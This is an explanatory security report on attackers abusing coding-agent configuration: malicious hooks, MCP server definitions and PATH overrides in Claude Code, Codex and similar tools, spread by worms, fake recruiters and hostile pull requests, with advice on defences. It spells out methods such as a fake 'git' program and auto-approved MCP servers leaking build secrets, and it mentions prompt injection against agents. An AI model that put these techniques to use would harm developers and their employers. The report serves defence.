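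The closest match to the API key flaw comes from Google. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two settings files that people had shared through VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. Both changed `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the address of a third-party proxy. The business behind one proxy accepts only cryptocurrency and has no verifiable legal entity. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra warn that such a file can silently redirect prompts, source code and credentials. However, both files included their own API key, which someone trying to steal the victim's key wouldn't need to supply. Customers may have installed the files themselves to get cut-price access to Claude, although they would still be exposing their code to the proxy's operator.

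### Worms and malicious packages

Most JavaScript projects depend on packages that other people publish on npm, a public registry. A package can include a script that runs during installation, so an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can run code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version.

A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spreads itself from one victim to the next, used this route. *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) describes a wave on May 11, 2026, in which the group TeamPCP compromised more than 170 packages on npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI. *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* (Carlsen-Phelan) reports that on May 19 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen account to publish malicious versions of about 323 npm packages. Developers download the affected packages millions of times a week.

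The worm first searched more than 130 file locations on the machine for credentials. It then wrote a `SessionStart` hook into the project's `.claude/settings.json` and added a similar task for Visual Studio Code. Whenever the developer started Claude Code in that project, the hook repeated the search. It also looked for other projects on the machine and added the same hook to them.

An installation script normally runs once, but the hook keeps running even after the developer deletes the package, because it is in the project's own folder. The trust dialog gave little protection because the worm wrote to existing projects, most of which the developer had presumably already accepted. If the developer then committed the altered file, colleagues would receive the hook too.

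Carlsen-Phelan describes hooks in project settings files. Walton tells developers to check `~/.claude/settings.json`, the user's own settings file, where a hook would run in every project. Anyone cleaning up after the worm should check both kinds of file.

Five other npm packages used a hook more clumsily in May 2026. According to *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions*, by the software security company SafeDep, two accounts called "superbase" and "micresoft" published them within an hour of each other under names resembling those of real packages. Each contained the same Linux program, an installation script that ran it, and a `.claude/settings.json` with a hook meant to run it again at every Claude Code session in the project.

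That is probably overstated, because npm puts a package's files in a subfolder called `node_modules`, and Claude Code doesn't normally read project settings from there. The hook would work only if someone started Claude Code inside the package's folder or copied the settings file to the top of the project. But the installation script had already run the program, so victims needed to replace their credentials either way.

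By June, attackers were adding such files directly to source repositories. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that affected 121 repositories. In one of them, a commit disguised as an automated dependency update added a 4.3 MB malicious script and five small configuration files that launched it, for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and npm. The script was too big for GitHub's code search to index, so a search could find only the launcher files. Miasma is much closer to what Check Point had warned about than Mini Shai-Hulud, which used the settings file to stay on a machine it had already infected. With Miasma, a developer could infect their machine by cloning a repository and accepting the folder.

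### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, covers intrusions at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe by a suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, the attackers first got in by posing as recruiters on job sites, with AI-generated profile pictures, and luring targets to fake video-meeting pages. These pages showed a supposed technical problem and instructions to fix it by running a diagnostic script, a trick known as ClickFix. The script was malicious, and the attackers then reached the companies' internal repositories.

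They then edited `.claude/settings.json` in those repositories so that starting Claude Code downloaded SOMBERMEME, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine). To avoid attention, they named their GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot.

ClickFix had tricked one person who believed a recruiter. The altered settings file could then infect any colleague who used Claude Code in the same repository, including people who would never have run a stranger's script. It also gave the attackers a way back in if the company found and cleaned the first machine.

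Cornelißen points out that none of this required a flaw in Claude Code, and that Google didn't say which type of hook the attackers used or publish technical signs for recognizing SOMBERMEME. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) adds that Google attributed the campaign only tentatively, named no victims and gave no figure for losses. The scale of the campaign is therefore unknown.

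### Other coding agents

Claude Code's competitors have similar weaknesses. Manifold Security's GitSpawn research covered eight flaws in seven coding agents, four of them unpatched at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). In each case, the agent ran a command from the project's Git configuration. The unpatched flaws were one of the two Claude Code routes and those in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. Qwen Code ran the command before the user had signed in.

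On the same day, OpenAI published three flaws of this kind in its agent, Codex, and credited them to three unrelated research groups. Manifold also found the pattern in agents it didn't name. As with the older editor flaws, an ordinary clone doesn't deliver the hostile configuration.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that trusting a project in Codex isn't enough to make its hooks run. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has skipped each hook until the user reviews its exact definition, and it uses a hash to detect changes, which require another review. Only hooks from an employer's managed configuration are exempt. A check like this in Claude Code would have alerted the developer to Mini Shai-Hulud's new hooks before they ran.

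The approval doesn't cover changes to a script that the hook runs, and it doesn't cover other features. In tests published in August 2026, Datadog Security Labs defined an MCP server in a project's `.codex/config.toml`, and Codex started it as soon as the researchers trusted the project.

They also found a way to run code in Claude Code without a hook or an MCP server. `PATH` is an environment variable that lists the folders where the system looks for programs. The researchers used the `env` block in `.claude/settings.json` to put a folder from the repository first in that list, and they put their own program, named `git`, in the folder. Once they had trusted the project, Claude Code tried to run Git at startup and ran their program instead. Their program passed each request to the real Git, so the session continued normally. Other variables can make Python, Node.js or Bash load an attacker's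 code, and the researchers argue that a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete.

### Build servers

A build server automatically builds and tests each change that someone proposes to a project. Some teams also run a coding agent on the server to review these proposed changes, called pull requests. Claude Code shows no trust dialog there, as in any scripted run. The server often holds secrets, such as the keys for publishing the software, and anyone can send a pull request to an open-source project.

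Anthropic's tool for this purpose, Claude Code Action, used to make the attack easier than it was on a developer's laptop. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, it fetched the pull request's version of the project, read `.mcp.json` from it and approved every MCP server listed there. A stranger only needed to add that file. The server started when a maintainer asked Claude to look at the pull request, or immediately if the project ran Claude automatically. It could then send the job's secrets to the stranger. Adversa AI demonstrated the attack on a test repository and received a planted dummy secret seconds after the job began.

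Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.74 of the action, and OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) dates the public record to July 16. Before Claude Code starts, the action now restores `.claude/` and `.mcp.json` from the base branch, which the project's maintainers control. So on build servers, Anthropic treats a stranger's branch differently from the repository it targets, much as Immersive Labs wanted it to do on developers' machines.

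The fix doesn't help teams whose own scripts run Claude Code on pull requests. It also can't stop prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains instructions meant to mislead the model. An agent reviewing a pull request has to read its text, even if a stranger wrote it. *GitInject* (2026) calls agents on build servers a natural target because they read untrusted text while holding elevated permissions. It also presents a framework for testing such attacks in real GitHub workflows.

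### What each defence stops and misses

Updating Claude Code closes the flaws that Anthropic has patched, including Check Point's three, but it doesn't stop a hook that runs as designed. An update can also introduce malicious code. On October 30, Hall (2026) reported in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that version 2.1.313 of the official Claude Code extension on the Cursor editor's marketplace contained a backdoor that allowed remote login to the machine. Cursor removed the release. Staying on old versions is still a bad idea because their flaws are public, but anyone who installed 2.1.313 should treat the machine as compromised.

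Developers can catch the simpler attacks by reading a project's configuration files before opening it. In `.claude/settings.json`, they should check hooks, `env` values and approvals for MCP servers. In `.mcp.json`, they should read each server's whole command, because Adversa AI showed that a malicious program can fit inside one. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold also recommends inspecting `.git/config` when a repository arrives as a folder or an archive. A web browser or a plain text viewer is safer for reading these files than Visual Studio Code, which can run a project's tasks when it opens the folder.

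Teams can apply the same check to changes in their own repositories. Cornelißen suggests using CODEOWNERS, a GitHub feature that assigns reviewers to particular files, for the agents' settings. If the company also requires those reviews, an intruder with one employee's account can't add a hook unnoticed.

But a careful reader can still miss an attack. The `PATH` trick needs only one plausible line in the settings and a file named `git`. Datadog Security Labs provides a search for risky settings but warns that finding nothing doesn't prove a repository safe. Malware scanners can miss attacks too. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a malicious task file, in a folder named `coding-challenge`, that security engines failed to detect for several days. Some attacks leave nothing suspicious in the configuration. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration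 by Mozilla's 0DIN in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code to prompt injection.

Managed settings take priority over anything in a repository, and Adversa AI recommends them for individual developers as well as employers. Setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to false there stops a project from approving all of its own servers. Adversa also recommends listing permitted servers in `enabledMcpjsonServers`, and believes the two settings together block its whole attack. They may not, because Claude Code generally merges lists from different levels, so a project might still be able to add its own server. Employers should test this with a harmless server before relying on it. Adversa's recommended settings also don't cover hooks or `PATH`, which need separate restrictions.

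A disposable environment is the strongest defence against an unfamiliar repository, because it works even if nobody recognizes the attack. The developer opens the project in a virtual machine or cloud workspace that contains no valuable credentials, then deletes it afterwards. Malicious code can still run there, but there is little to steal and there are no other projects to infect. Claude Code needs access to a model, so one credential is hard to leave out, but using a separate API key with a low spending limit, in a Workspace with no files, limits the loss if it is stolen. This defence wouldn't have helped MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's victims much, because the altered settings were in their own companies' repositories, where developers need real credentials for their work.

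Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code on build servers that handle untrusted pull requests. This stops strangers' attacks completely, but open-source maintainers lose automated review of the contributions that most need checking. They could instead run the agent in a job that has no secrets and can't change the repository. Requiring a maintainer to start each review isn't enough, because in the Claude Code Action flaw the maintainer's request could trigger the attack. None of these restrictions would stop an attacker who had taken over a trusted colleague's account.

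After an attack, victims need to remove the malicious code and then replace every key and password it could have read. Walton advises disabling Mini Shai-Hulud's background services before replacing credentials, since a worm that is still running could steal the new ones. A leftover hook could also steal them at the next session. Victims need to act quickly because the worm checks stolen npm tokens as soon as it has them, and Carlsen-Phelan tells victims to assume that the attackers have already used theirs. Replacing keys ends the thief's access, but it doesn't recover copied source code or withdraw a malicious package the thief published under the victim's name.

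### Example: a coding test from a recruiter

Recruiters commonly test programmers by giving them a limited time to fix a bug in a repository, and attackers imitate this. *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) covers one such campaign. Datadog Security Labs mentions another, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from it.

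The applicant has the latest version of Claude Code and starts it in the cloned folder. A dialog appears for them to confirm that they created the project or trust it. Neither is true, but they can't use Claude Code on the test without accepting, so they press Enter. A hook in `.claude/settings.json` copies their SSH keys, GitHub token and cryptocurrency wallet to the attacker's server. The session looks normal, and the applicant fixes the bug and submits the answer.

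Updating made no difference here, because the hook ran as designed. Reading the settings file on GitHub's website before cloning would have revealed the hook, but the attacker could have hidden the malware elsewhere. SentinelLabs' *Don’t Call Us, We’ll Call Your APIs* (2026) describes fake interview projects that used the lock file of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, to fetch malware from a registry the attackers controlled. An applicant who searched such a project for hooks and MCP servers would find none, and could install the malware by following the instructions for the test.

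The applicant would do better to create a virtual machine for the test, with no GitHub login, no wallet and a new API key limited to a few dollars. They can clone the repository there, use Claude Code as usual, then copy out only the text of their fix, delete the machine and revoke the key. This takes perhaps half an hour the first time, which is hard to spare under a deadline, so it is worth preparing before a job search begins.

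If the applicant has already opened the project on their laptop, they should disconnect it from the network and use another computer to revoke their keys and move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet. They shouldn't put new keys on the laptop until they have wiped it, or at least checked the user settings and every other project for added hooks. If the laptop belongs to their current employer, they need to tell the employer's security team immediately, even if that means admitting they were looking for another job. The attacker may already have access to the company's repositories and could add a hook that affects everyone else who works there.
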